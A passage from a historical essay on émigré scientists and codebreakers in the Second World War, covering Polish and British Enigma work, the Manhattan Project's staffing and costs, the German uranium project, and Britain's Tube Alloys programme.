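In May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the message key twice, which made the sheets useless. Welchman's section relied on German operators' careless habits to keep breaking messages until the first British *bombes* arrived later that year. Turing had designed the bombe, and Welchman improved it. It tested a guessed piece of German text against an intercepted message, so it did not need a doubled key. The only idea it took from the Polish bomba was driving several sets of rotors automatically through their positions. Britain therefore contributed important ideas as well as labour and factories.

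The British Tabulating Machine Company built the bombes. Bletchley Park had eight to twelve in August 1941 and about 200 by the end of the war, when nearly 2,000 people ran and maintained them. Heriot-Watt University puts the number of people decoding Axis messages by then at 10,000. Most of them were not mathematicians, and the total must include many typists, translators and filing clerks. In 1933 the Polish effort had consisted of three mathematicians, who found the settings, and five or six people who used them to decipher messages.

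The US Navy wanted its own codebreaking machines because German submarines had adopted a four-rotor Enigma. In September 1942 it approved about $2 million for them, and the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, built about 120.

Bletchley Park also needed people to decide what to intercept and what to do with the results. Welchman arranged for radio stations to send the opening of each message by teleprinter, so that his staff could pick out the promising ones before the full texts arrived by motorcycle. Other sections turned the deciphered messages into intelligence, and special units delivered it to commanders without revealing its source. Welchman argued that the bombes would have achieved little without this organisation.

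Enigma also became harder to break. The Bletchley statistician Jack Good pointed out, in a response printed with Rejewski's article, that the German navy chose its three rotors from eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 orders. The American Mathematical Society's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* notes that German methods in the early 1930s were fortunately simple enough for a tiny group to handle. A few years later, a small country could no longer compete, even though its mathematicians were as good as before.

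### The Poles in exile

When Germany invaded, the Poles destroyed their equipment and fled to Romania with two Enigma copies. Bertrand brought fifteen of the Poles, including the three mathematicians, to a château near Paris. In December 1939 the British asked to have the mathematicians at Bletchley Park, but the mathematicians' chief, Gwido Langer, insisted that they stay in France, where the Polish army in exile was forming. The two centres exchanged results by teleprinter. In the first half of 1940 they found 126 daily settings, 105 at Bletchley Park and 21 by the Poles. Welchman thought the Polish total a remarkable achievement for three men who also had to decipher the messages.

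After France fell, Bertrand flew the group to Algeria and then set them up secretly in the unoccupied south of France. They intercepted few messages there and, as Rejewski put it, "could not even dream" of planning machines like Britain's. Różycki drowned in January 1942 when his ship sank in the Mediterranean. That November the Germans occupied the south, and the survivors tried to escape through Spain. The Germans caught Langer and his deputy and held them until 1945. Rejewski and Zygalski crossed the Pyrenees, where their guide robbed them at gunpoint. They then spent more than three months in Spanish prisons and reached Britain on 3 August 1943.

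The two men joined the Polish army as privates and worked on SS and SD hand ciphers at a Polish unit in Boxmoor, north-west of London. They never worked on Enigma again, and the British codebreaker Alan Stripp compared their assignment to "using racehorses to pull wagons".

Secrecy alone does not adequately explain why Britain excluded the two men, since they already knew that it could read Enigma. British officials may also have had doubts about them because they had been in Vichy France and Spanish prisons, and colleagues of theirs were in German hands. Few people at Bletchley Park knew what the Poles had done, and Welchman did not appreciate his debt to Rejewski until 1981. By 1943 their exclusion probably did Britain little harm, because the methods had changed and Bletchley Park had plenty of mathematicians. It would have mattered much more in 1940, when Britain wanted them but could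 not get them.

### People from Germany

The best-known German-born staff at Bletchley Park had left Germany before Hitler took power. Rolf Noskwith was born in Chemnitz to a Jewish family that moved to England in 1932, when he was about thirteen. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined the naval Enigma section in June 1941, where he helped break messages that the Germans had enciphered twice so that only officers could read them. Walter Ettinghausen, born in Munich, went to school in London long before 1933 and taught German at Oxford. He joined Bletchley Park in 1941 and led a team that translated naval messages and passed them to the Admiralty. Neither man was an émigré scientist, and both were educated mostly in Britain.

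Refugees played a larger part in listening to prisoners. From 1942 Britain held captured German generals in some comfort at Trent Park, a country house north of London, and hid microphones in their rooms. The first listeners were mostly British, but they struggled with dialect and military slang. In 1943 the army began to replace them with German and Austrian refugees, many of whom it had previously allowed to serve only in a labour corps. About a hundred refugees eventually worked at Trent Park and two similar houses.

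In March 1943 the microphones recorded General Wilhelm von Thoma talking about Germany's long-range rockets. The recording, together with aerial photographs and agents' reports, helped lead to the bombing of the rocket centre at Peenemünde that August. The listeners also heard generals describe mass killings of Jews. Britain could easily afford the few houses, microphones and recording equipment this work needed, but native speakers of German were much harder to find. The refugees contributed their language, not scientific training, so the case provides little evidence of what Germany lost by dismissing its scientists.

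### How much time the Poles saved

Estimates of what Britain gained from the Polish gift vary widely. Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, estimated in the official history that without the Poles the first bombe would have arrived in January 1941 instead of May 1940, a delay of eight months. Welchman called this "utter nonsense". He noted that Hinsley elsewhere gives August 1940 as the date of the first bombe. He also argued that early success with the sheets had allowed him to recruit the people who kept the work going after May 1940. He thought British work on Enigma might never have got started without the Poles. The historian Hugh Sebag-Montefiore concluded that Britain would have made substantial breaks into army and air force Enigma only after November 1941, with the help of captured equipment, and into naval Enigma only after late 1942.

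Hinsley's estimate of eight months is probably too low even on his own assumptions. Britain began reading Enigma in January 1940 using the sheets rather than the bombe, so a first bombe in January 1941 would have meant a delay of at least a year. Sebag-Montefiore's date implies a delay of nearly two years. Welchman's "never" seems too pessimistic, because Rejewski believed that only the entry wiring had held Knox up, and someone might have guessed it or captured a machine. The most plausible estimate is therefore a saving of one to two years on army and air force messages.

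Hinsley also estimated that reading enemy ciphers shortened the war by at least two years, but that figure covers the whole Allied effort, not just the Polish share. Britain also could not make full use of the time it gained. Welchman dates the best period of Enigma intelligence from the autumn of 1942, when the Allies had enough forces to act on it and a reliable way of getting it to commanders. The early start mattered mainly because it gave Bletchley Park time to build its organisation before then.

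## Émigrés in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved $90 million for the bomb programme, and the US Army began to take it over from the civilian scientists. The Army first ran it from offices in Manhattan, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been supervising military construction, took command in September. That autumn he chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct a new laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists would design the bombs. Groves and Oppenheimer were American-born, as were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project from Washington. The émigrés worked below this level, mostly at Los Alamos and at the University of Chicago.

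### The reactors

A bomb can use either uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium differs chemically from uranium, so chemists can extract it without separating isotopes. The possibility of producing plutonium gave a military purpose to the slow chain reaction that Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had been pursuing since 1939. Early in 1942 Arthur Compton brought the work together at Chicago in what he called the Metallurgical Laboratory.

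Fermi, an exile from Italy, planned the first reactor and directed the crew that built it under the stands of a university sports ground. It sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, producing about half a watt. Szilard had worked out with Fermi how to space the uranium through the graphite, and the two later shared the reactor patent. Szilard had also recognised that commercial graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and pressed manufacturers until they made it purer. In 1939 he had asked the government for about $2,000 worth of graphite. The finished reactor used about 330 tonnes of it, along with 45 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide.

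Fermi was an enemy alien until October 1942, when the government removed Italians from that category. Later that month Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused to sign it. Szilard kept his post at Chicago, but Groves had agents follow him, and Szilard never ran a large part of the project.

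Eugene Wigner led the Chicago theorists who designed the large reactors for Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state. The laboratory's engineers had planned to cool the reactors with helium gas, but Wigner's group argued for river water. The group finished a design by January 1943, which the American chemical company Du Pont adopted and built. Wigner thought Du Pont slow and overcautious. Its engineers, following the company's habit of leaving a safety margin, insisted on about a third more fuel channels than he had called for. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, a fission product absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction died within a day, and Du Pont needed the extra channels to reach full power.

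James Franck, who had resigned from Göttingen in 1933, headed the Chicago laboratory's chemistry division, although a young American, Glenn Seaborg, led the work on extracting plutonium. Franck took the job on the condition that, if the United States had a bomb before any other country, he could give his views on its use to someone at the top of the government, and Compton agreed.

### Los Alamos

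Hans Bethe left radar research in 1943 to head the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the most senior job that any refugee from Germany held in the project. His staff calculated critical masses and predicted how the bombs would behave, often before anyone had enough material for an experiment.

Edward Teller had wanted the post and resented not getting it. He preferred to work on the "Super", a far more powerful weapon based on fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Oppenheimer eventually gave him a separate group for it. Fermi moved to Los Alamos in 1944 to head his own division, which absorbed Teller's group. Victor Weisskopf, a Viennese physicist, served as Bethe's deputy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he led the calculations of the first explosion's expected effects, including its light and the chance of fallout. John von Neumann kept his position at Princeton and came as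 a consultant. He was the leading authority on the mathematics of explosions, which few nuclear physicists knew much about.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls joined the project with the scientists Britain sent. Britain made Frisch a citizen within days so that he could go. At Los Alamos he led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, which he and Peierls had estimated in Birmingham at 600 grams. Peierls first worked in New York on separating isotopes. In February 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, at Oppenheimer's request, to take over the work that Teller had neglected. He later headed the British scientists there.

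### How many émigrés were in charge

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes in *Scientist Refugees and the Manhattan Project* that refugees made up "a startling proportion of the most famous names" on the project, but fame is a poor way to choose a sample. Becker and colleagues took the "key scientists" in their chart from a Wikipedia list, so the chart illustrates the émigrés' prominence but does not measure their share of the work. The museum's *List of European Refugees* lists 39 people as involved with the project, including Fermi's wife and two children, a Belgian mining executive, and Einstein, who never worked at any of the project's sites.

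Secrecy also distorted the public's idea of who mattered. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the physics was the easiest part to declassify in 1945, because physicists everywhere already knew much of it. Officials kept the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering secret. Wellerstein argues that this helped make the bomb look like a triumph of physics, the field in which the refugees were most prominent.

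By the autumn of 1944, only two of the seven technical divisions at Los Alamos had heads who were exiles from Germany or Italy, Bethe and Fermi respectively. Americans headed the other five, counting as American George Kistiakowsky, who had fled the Russian Revolution, taken his doctorate in Berlin and moved to the United States in 1926.

Below the division heads, the laboratory had several dozen groups. At least five of the group leaders were émigrés from Germany or the countries it controlled: Frisch, Peierls, Teller, Weisskopf and George Placzek. Placzek, a physicist from what is now the Czech Republic, is a borderline case because he was already working abroad when Germany occupied his country. Two more Italian exiles, Emilio Segrè and Bruno Rossi, also led groups. Émigrés from Germany and the countries it controlled ran one division in seven and a small minority of the groups.

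Émigrés' share was much larger in theoretical physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports, based on a May 1945 roster, that about two thirds of the Theoretical Division's leaders were Jewish, and describes eight of them. Five of the eight were émigrés: Bethe, Weisskopf, von Neumann, Peierls and Placzek. The other three, Richard Feynman, Robert Serber and Joseph Hirschfelder, were Americans. If those eight made up two thirds of the leadership, the division had about twelve leaders, and roughly two in five were émigrés.

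Americans also directed the main efforts to produce the explosive material. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley developed a way to separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Harold Urey and John Dunning at Columbia worked on separating them as a gas, and Philip Abelson worked on separating them as a liquid. Wigner's reactors were the only large plants for which an émigré led the basic design.

### What the plants cost

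Wellerstein's cost figures run to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same figures, citing Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. No source gives comparable labour figures for each site, so the last column mixes counts of workers and residents.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% | About 75,000 residents in 1945 |
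| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% | 50,000 in the construction camp at its peak |
| Raw materials | Uranium, graphite and others | $103 million | 5% | – |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% | About 2,000 workers; 6,000 residents in 1945 |
| Research and development | Work at other laboratories | $70 million | 4% | – |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% | – |
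| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the graphite reactors | $27 million | 1% | – |
| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% | 125,310 workers at the peak, June 1944 |

The National Park Service puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at over $30 billion in 2023 dollars. Wellerstein also estimates $30 billion, but in 2012 dollars, because he adjusted for production workers' wages.

More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Two plants at Oak Ridge, one separating uranium isotopes as a gas and the other with magnets, accounted for just over half of the project's cost. Nearly three quarters of all spending went to building and equipping sites, and the rest to running them. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

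Early cost estimates were far too low. The MAUD Committee expected a gas separation plant to cost about $20 million, but the one at Oak Ridge cost $512 million. Compton's committee expected the whole project to cost between $80 million and $130 million, and it cost about 15 to 24 times as much. The difference arose partly because the government paid for several methods at once, since nobody knew which would work. It spent $27 million on heavy water in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors, but hardly used the heavy water during the war.

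The Army was less surprised by the cost than the scientists were. Colonel James Marshall, who first ran the Army's part of the project, later said that he had never heard of atomic fission but knew that $90 million was not enough to build four plants. His deputy had just finished a single TNT factory in Pennsylvania for $128 million.

Another article by Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the peak contractor workforce across the whole project at 125,310, a figure from the Army's own personnel history. Lee cites this article but gives around 125,000 as the workforce at Los Alamos by the end of the war. Wellerstein puts Los Alamos at "a couple thousand people at most", and the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives the town's whole population in 1945 as 6,000. Lee's figures for Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford add up to about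 251,000, twice the project's peak.

Even the correct peak employment figure understates how many people the project needed, because workers kept leaving. On the construction sites, an average of 20 per cent left each month at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project before the end of the war.

The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, relied on government power to find workers during a labour shortage. It recorded in its official history that it had hired everyone from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. It held the highest national priority for labour, so employment offices sent suitable applicants to its sites before offering them other work. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, officials made other companies release theirs, even when those companies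 objected and were doing urgent war work. People who left while the project still needed them could not take another job for sixty days. The District also paid some scientists more than it thought they deserved, because it could not do without them.

The Manhattan Project was a small part of the American war effort. It took a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war, about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity and, at the peak, about 0.2 per cent of its labour force. Even so, when Niels Bohr saw the project, he reportedly told Teller that the Americans had turned their whole country into a factory, just as he had predicted. Because copper was scarce, the Army borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets at Oak Ridge. Few countries could have spared so much for something that might not work.

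### The British mission

Britain and the United States stopped sharing most of their nuclear work in the second half of 1942, after the US Army took over the American project. Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange with an agreement at Quebec in August 1943. According to *The British Mission*, by Dennis Fakley, a scientific adviser at the British defence ministry, the British then learned that the American project was already expected to cost more than $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. According to monthly accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, the United States spent $345 million on the project in 1943. At that rate, it spent as much about every two days as Britain did in a year.

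James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, decided that Britain should give up building its own bomb during the war and send its scientists to America. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) attributes Britain's acceptance of American leadership to a lack of resources for a full programme while the country was fighting for survival.

Fakley counts about 35 people in the British mission at Berkeley and 19 at Los Alamos. Four of the 19 had left Germany or countries it took over: Frisch, Peierls, Placzek and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish exile. Lee also lists Egon Bretscher among the refugees, but he was Swiss. Most of the others were British. Most émigrés on the project, including Bethe, Teller, Wigner, Szilard and Franck, had come through American universities and were not part of the British mission.

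The British scientists were few but senior. Fakley counted six who headed joint groups, three of them émigrés. Some of the mission's most valuable work came from people born in Britain. James Tuck made a suggestion for the plutonium bomb that Rossi later thought essential to having it ready by August 1945. William Penney, an expert on blast, joined the committee that chose the Japanese targets.

The mission did less well at predicting what American industry could do. Franz Simon and other émigrés at Oxford had worked out a method of separating uranium as a gas in 1940, and Britain had ordered four small prototypes for £150,000. In the winter of 1943–44 about sixteen British experts reviewed the plans for the gas plant at Oak Ridge. They had needed two years to get their own prototypes working, and they doubted that the Americans could reach full production before the end of 1946. They offended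 their hosts, and most of them went home. Their doubts were still useful, because Chadwick and Mark Oliphant used the review to persuade Groves to enrich the uranium only partly in the gas plant and finish the enrichment in the magnet plant. By June 1945 the gas plant was supplying enriched uranium.

### Whether the bomb would have come later without them

American officials disagreed about Britain's contribution, and Groves's own assessments were inconsistent. Lee quotes the project's official history as calling British help "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering part "practically nil". People often attribute the second phrase to Groves, who commissioned the history, but Lee does not. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves thanked the British mission for its "great contributions to the success of our project". In his 1960s memoir he called the British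 merely helpful, but also wrote that without their continued interest the United States would probably not have had a bomb in time for Hiroshima.

Groves's statements conflict less than they seem to. He could believe both that British engineers had built almost nothing and that British pressure had got the Americans moving in 1941. He consistently held that the United States could have managed without the British scientists who came over.

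Bethe thought more highly of the British mission than Groves did. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes him as calling its help "absolutely essential" to his division's work. He said that without it the final weapon might well have been considerably less efficient, but he did not say that there would have been no weapon. He was in a better position than Groves to judge the physics, though he was an old friend of Peierls. A publisher's summary of Ferenc Szasz's *British Scientists and the Manhattan Project* goes further and calls the mission vital to completing the project, but the publisher has an interest in promoting the book.

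Lee concludes that the United States would have built a bomb before Germany with or without British support, but that the date might have been different. She asks whether a weapon would have been ready in August 1945, but does not estimate the delay. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the MAUD Committee the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb. Because her judgement concerns the decision of 1941, it supports the importance of Frisch and Peierls, whose memorandum led to the committee, but is little evidence of what the scientists who crossed the Atlantic in 1943 contributed.

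How much time the émigrés saved depends on whether they sped up the part of the project that finished last. The uranium bomb was ready by early May 1945 except for the uranium, which Oak Ridge did not finish supplying until July. Slower calculations at Los Alamos would therefore have delayed the bomb only if they had slipped by months. The memorandum probably led to an earlier start on the plants, which would have brought the bomb forward.

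The schedule for the plutonium bomb had less slack. In 1944 the scientists learned that their first design would not work with plutonium from Hanford, and they finished a replacement barely in time for the test on 16 July 1945. Bethe, Peierls and von Neumann all worked on the replacement, which could easily have taken months longer without them. Losing Wigner could also have caused a delay of months, because he worked on the design of the reactors that Hanford needed to produce plutonium.

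Others might have filled some of these places. Serber and Feynman were outstanding theorists, and American physicists could have designed reactors, although perhaps not as quickly. Fermi would have been the hardest to replace, because he was equally good at theory and experiment, but he had emigrated from Italy, not Germany. How much longer the bomb would have taken without the émigrés from Germany cannot be known. Several months seems a fair guess, and a year or more is possible if the Frisch–Peierls memorandum was as influential as Gowing believed.

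Delaying the bomb by even a few months would have mattered in 1945. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and the United States had planned to invade the country's southernmost main island on 1 November. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that without the atomic bombs Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November. Historians dispute this, but if it is right, a delay of about five months would have meant that the war ended before the bomb was ready. The émigrés may therefore have determined whether the United States had a bomb to use in 1945, though they are much less likely to have determined whether it ever built one.

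### The émigrés and the use of the bomb

The émigrés had worked on the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test, so the bomb played no part in defeating the regime that had driven them out.

Lise Meitner turned down a place at Los Alamos because she wanted nothing to do with a bomb. Bohr, who visited the laboratory as a consultant, tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. The two leaders rejected this in September 1944 and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated to make sure he leaked nothing.

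Rotblat had begun thinking about a bomb in 1939 as a way to deter Hitler from using one. Late in 1944, after Chadwick told him that the Germans had given up their attempt, Rotblat asked to go home. By his account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. After Chadwick told him about it, Rotblat showed that much of it was false. Officials let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so few of them knew that he had made a protest. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience, and his departure had no visible effect on the work.

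In March 1945 Szilard tried again to reach Roosevelt, with another letter of introduction from Einstein, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, at his home in South Carolina. Szilard recalled that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe and suggested that Szilard, as a Hungarian, ought to welcome this. Szilard thought the bomb would start an arms race.

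At Chicago, Franck now used the condition he had set when he took the job. He chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, who was, like Franck, a refugee from Göttingen. In their report of 11 June, they argued that other countries would soon have bombs whatever the United States did, because the basic science was no secret. If the United States attacked Japan by surprise, they argued, it would therefore lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control. They proposed first showing the weapon to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

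Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. It was probably too late, because on 1 June a committee under Stimson had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Four scientists who advised that committee, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration but reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war.

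The exiles had no common position. Officials did consult one of them, and he helped advise against the course that Franck wanted. Von Neumann sat with Penney on the committee that chose the targets. When Szilard asked Teller to support a petition at Los Alamos, Teller replied that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the weapon just because they happened to have worked it out.

American scientists who objected had no more success than the refugees. Four of the seven members of Franck's committee were not émigrés. In July Compton had 150 scientists at Chicago polled on how the bomb should be used. Only 15 per cent wanted to use it in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Being foreign made Szilard easier to distrust, but the government, which had paid for the plants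 and owned what they produced, did not consider itself bound by the views of anyone who had worked there.

Szilard's petition asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy people at Chicago signed it. He sent it through official channels on 17 July, and Groves's office passed it to Stimson's on 1 August. Truman was then still at the Potsdam conference in Germany and probably never saw it.

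## Bomb projects in Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–1952

The United States had émigrés, money, factories and a determined government, so its success in building a bomb does not show which mattered most. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union also worked on nuclear fission, but with different combinations of scientists and resources. Germany had expelled many physicists but kept some excellent ones. Britain had émigrés and an early lead, while the Soviet Union had hardly any émigrés but a government ready to spend. The comparison is rough because the countries started at different times and under different pressures.

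### The German uranium project

In April 1939 an official of the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency, gathered a group of scientists to study fission. When war broke out, Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, took over this "Uranium Club". Its members included Werner Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and the physical chemist Paul Harteck. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, argues that the project mattered mainly because of the fear it caused. He finds it hard to imagine the United States paying for a bomb without that fear.

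The German project was small. According to Walker, it had a few dozen scientists in the first two years of the war. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives its wartime budget as about 10 million marks. That was about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, half of what a single plant at Oak Ridge spent on electricity.

Germany spent about 2 billion marks, or 200 times as much, on the V-2, a long-range rocket. Popp and colleagues judge this about as heavy a burden, relative to the size of the economy, as the Manhattan Project was for the United States. Some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the rocket, and a third of them died. Germany could therefore carry out an enormous weapons project during the war. But the V-2 improved on a known technology, and engineers could fix its faults one by one. When rockets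 kept exploding on their way back through the atmosphere, for example, they packed glass wool around the explosive. Nobody could develop an atomic bomb by repeated trials, because each one would use up most of the available material.

Until the middle of 1942, German reactor experiments kept pace with American ones. That spring in Leipzig, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel produced more neutrons than they put in, using 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and serves the same purpose as graphite. Enrico Fermi's group reached the same stage in Chicago a month or two later with 32 tonnes of graphite. After that, the Americans pulled far ahead. Germany made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge alone held about 100 tonnes.

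### The decision of 1942

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union in trouble, German research offices received orders to stop work that would not produce results in time for the war. Army Ordnance decided that uranium could not affect the outcome and handed the project back to the Reich Research Council. Heisenberg then told political leaders in a talk that uranium-235 and plutonium were explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". He argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but he did not promise one in time for the war.

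The armaments minister, Albert Speer, supported the research but did not order an industrial programme. Popp and colleagues, citing Speer's memoirs, write that he launched the V-2 programme only after becoming convinced in June 1942 that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile.

Walker attributes the decision to the course of the war. Germany did not seem to need new weapons while it was winning quickly, and it could not wait for them once the war turned. He argues that the state never attempted the necessary industrial effort, but that the scientists made as much progress as their materials allowed.

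Popp and colleagues agree about the state but disagree about the scientists. Their main evidence is a report that Army Ordnance prepared in February 1942, based on 140 secret papers. Its introduction describes plutonium as a promising explosive, which German scientists could have inferred from an American article as early as June 1940. But the technical chapters contain no work on plutonium or on splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons, the process a uranium bomb requires. Walker has also relied on an Army report, and a 1991 letter in Physics Today objected that his main evidence for a considered decision in 1942 was a single anonymous document.

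### What the Farm Hall recordings show

After Germany's defeat, the Allies interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 to January 1946. All but Max von Laue had worked on uranium. British intelligence hid microphones in the house and recorded the scientists' reactions to the news of Hiroshima on 6 August.

The Nuclear Museum quotes Heisenberg as saying, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb would need very little. About a week later, Heisenberg presented a better but still inaccurate calculation to the others. Walker thinks much of the confusion came from a lack of information and wounded pride. Even so, Heisenberg would hardly have needed a week if he had already worked out the critical mass.

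The recordings are much weaker evidence of what the scientists had wanted. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Erich Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, called this absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. He may have meant that they feared promising too much, that they did not want Hitler to have the weapon, or both.

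The record is also incomplete. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the listeners transcribed only what they thought important, mostly technical talk, and then reused the discs. Only the English translation survives, apart from a few passages. On 8 August the scientists agreed on a statement that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Bagge later helped publish a doctored version of his diary to support the claim that the scientists had never seriously considered building a bomb. In the original, he had complained that some of Germany's best physicists did not "lift a finger" to help isolate uranium-235.

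### Why Germany did not build a bomb

The expulsions probably harmed the German bomb project most by sending away Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which left officials without a sound estimate on which to base a decision. But Popp and colleagues also think the physicists who remained were more than capable of writing one, since many of them had studied under the same teachers. The émigrés in the United States had missed the same idea for over a year. Losing so many theorists therefore made it less likely, but not impossible, that someone in Germany would do the calculation.

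Scientific error explains less of the German project's failure than historians once thought. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for a practical reactor, so Army Ordnance chose heavy water. Germany depended on a factory in occupied Norway for its supply, which at first was only 10 kilograms a month. Popp and colleagues cite recent research that Bothe's measurement was correct and that German graphite was less pure than the American graphite Leo Szilard had insisted on. Heisenberg, among others, later assumed that Bothe had made a mistake.

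The lack of cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, did more damage. Before anyone had a working reactor, a cyclotron was the only practical way to make enough plutonium to study. In 1939 the United States had nine, while Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn and an unfinished cyclotron in Heidelberg. Army Ordnance gave Bothe no help with the Heidelberg machine, and he did not get it running until shortly before the war ended. German forces captured cyclotrons in Copenhagen and Paris, but according to Popp and colleagues, Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Danish one to Germany.

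Bombing and shortages held back Harteck's work on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning a gas. They would also very probably have prevented Germany from operating plants like those at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge's electricity use would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's supply, and plants of that size would have been easy targets for bombers. But most of the bombing came after 1942, so it cannot explain why Germany had not started building such plants earlier.

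Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but they think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost roughly half as much as the V-2 programme, so money alone did not rule out a plutonium bomb. Germany's priorities are therefore the best explanation for why it did not build one, but those priorities depended partly on the missing calculation. In 1940 the government was winning the war and saw no need for a new weapon, and no physicist had given it a convincing reason to reconsider.

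The Allies could have worked out some of this from German journals, which published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Peierls followed the journals for British intelligence in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. He and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported again in August 1942 and were not greatly alarmed, but their reports could not rule out a secret project. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, gives 1944 as the year of the discovery that Germany would not have a bomb in time.

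### Tube Alloys

Britain had the calculation that Germany lacked, and it gave émigrés a larger role once the government had approved a programme, Tube Alloys. Officials had kept Frisch and Peierls off the MAUD Committee, but Peierls and Franz Simon sat on the technical committee of Tube Alloys. Wallace Akers, research director of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), ran the programme.

Simon, who later called himself Francis, led the work at Oxford on separating isotopes by gaseous diffusion. The method uses uranium hexafluoride, which easily becomes a gas. Its molecules have a mass of 349 atomic mass units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. At the same temperature, the lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they hit a barrier more often and a larger share of them passes through its holes. Simon proposed a barrier of thin metal with millions of microscopic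 holes.

The ratio of the two speeds is the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. One pass through a barrier can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Enriching uranium from 0.7 per cent uranium-235 to 90 per cent requires raising that ratio about 1,280-fold. Even a perfect plant, multiplying the ratio by 1.0043 at each stage, would need nearly 1,700 stages. Each stage needs pumps and barriers that can withstand a highly corrosive gas.

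Peierls and Fuchs guided a team of about seventy people who tested prototype equipment in a Welsh valley. In 1943 Churchill asked what it would take to build a full-sized plant in wartime Britain. The estimate was as much as £50 million, ten times what the MAUD Committee had expected, and even that was too low, since the gas plant at Oak Ridge cost over twice as much. The programme would also have needed 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and half a gigawatt of electricity. It would have disrupted other war work and probably produced nothing in time to affect the war in Europe. Churchill's advisers unanimously recommended that Britain first try again to secure American cooperation.

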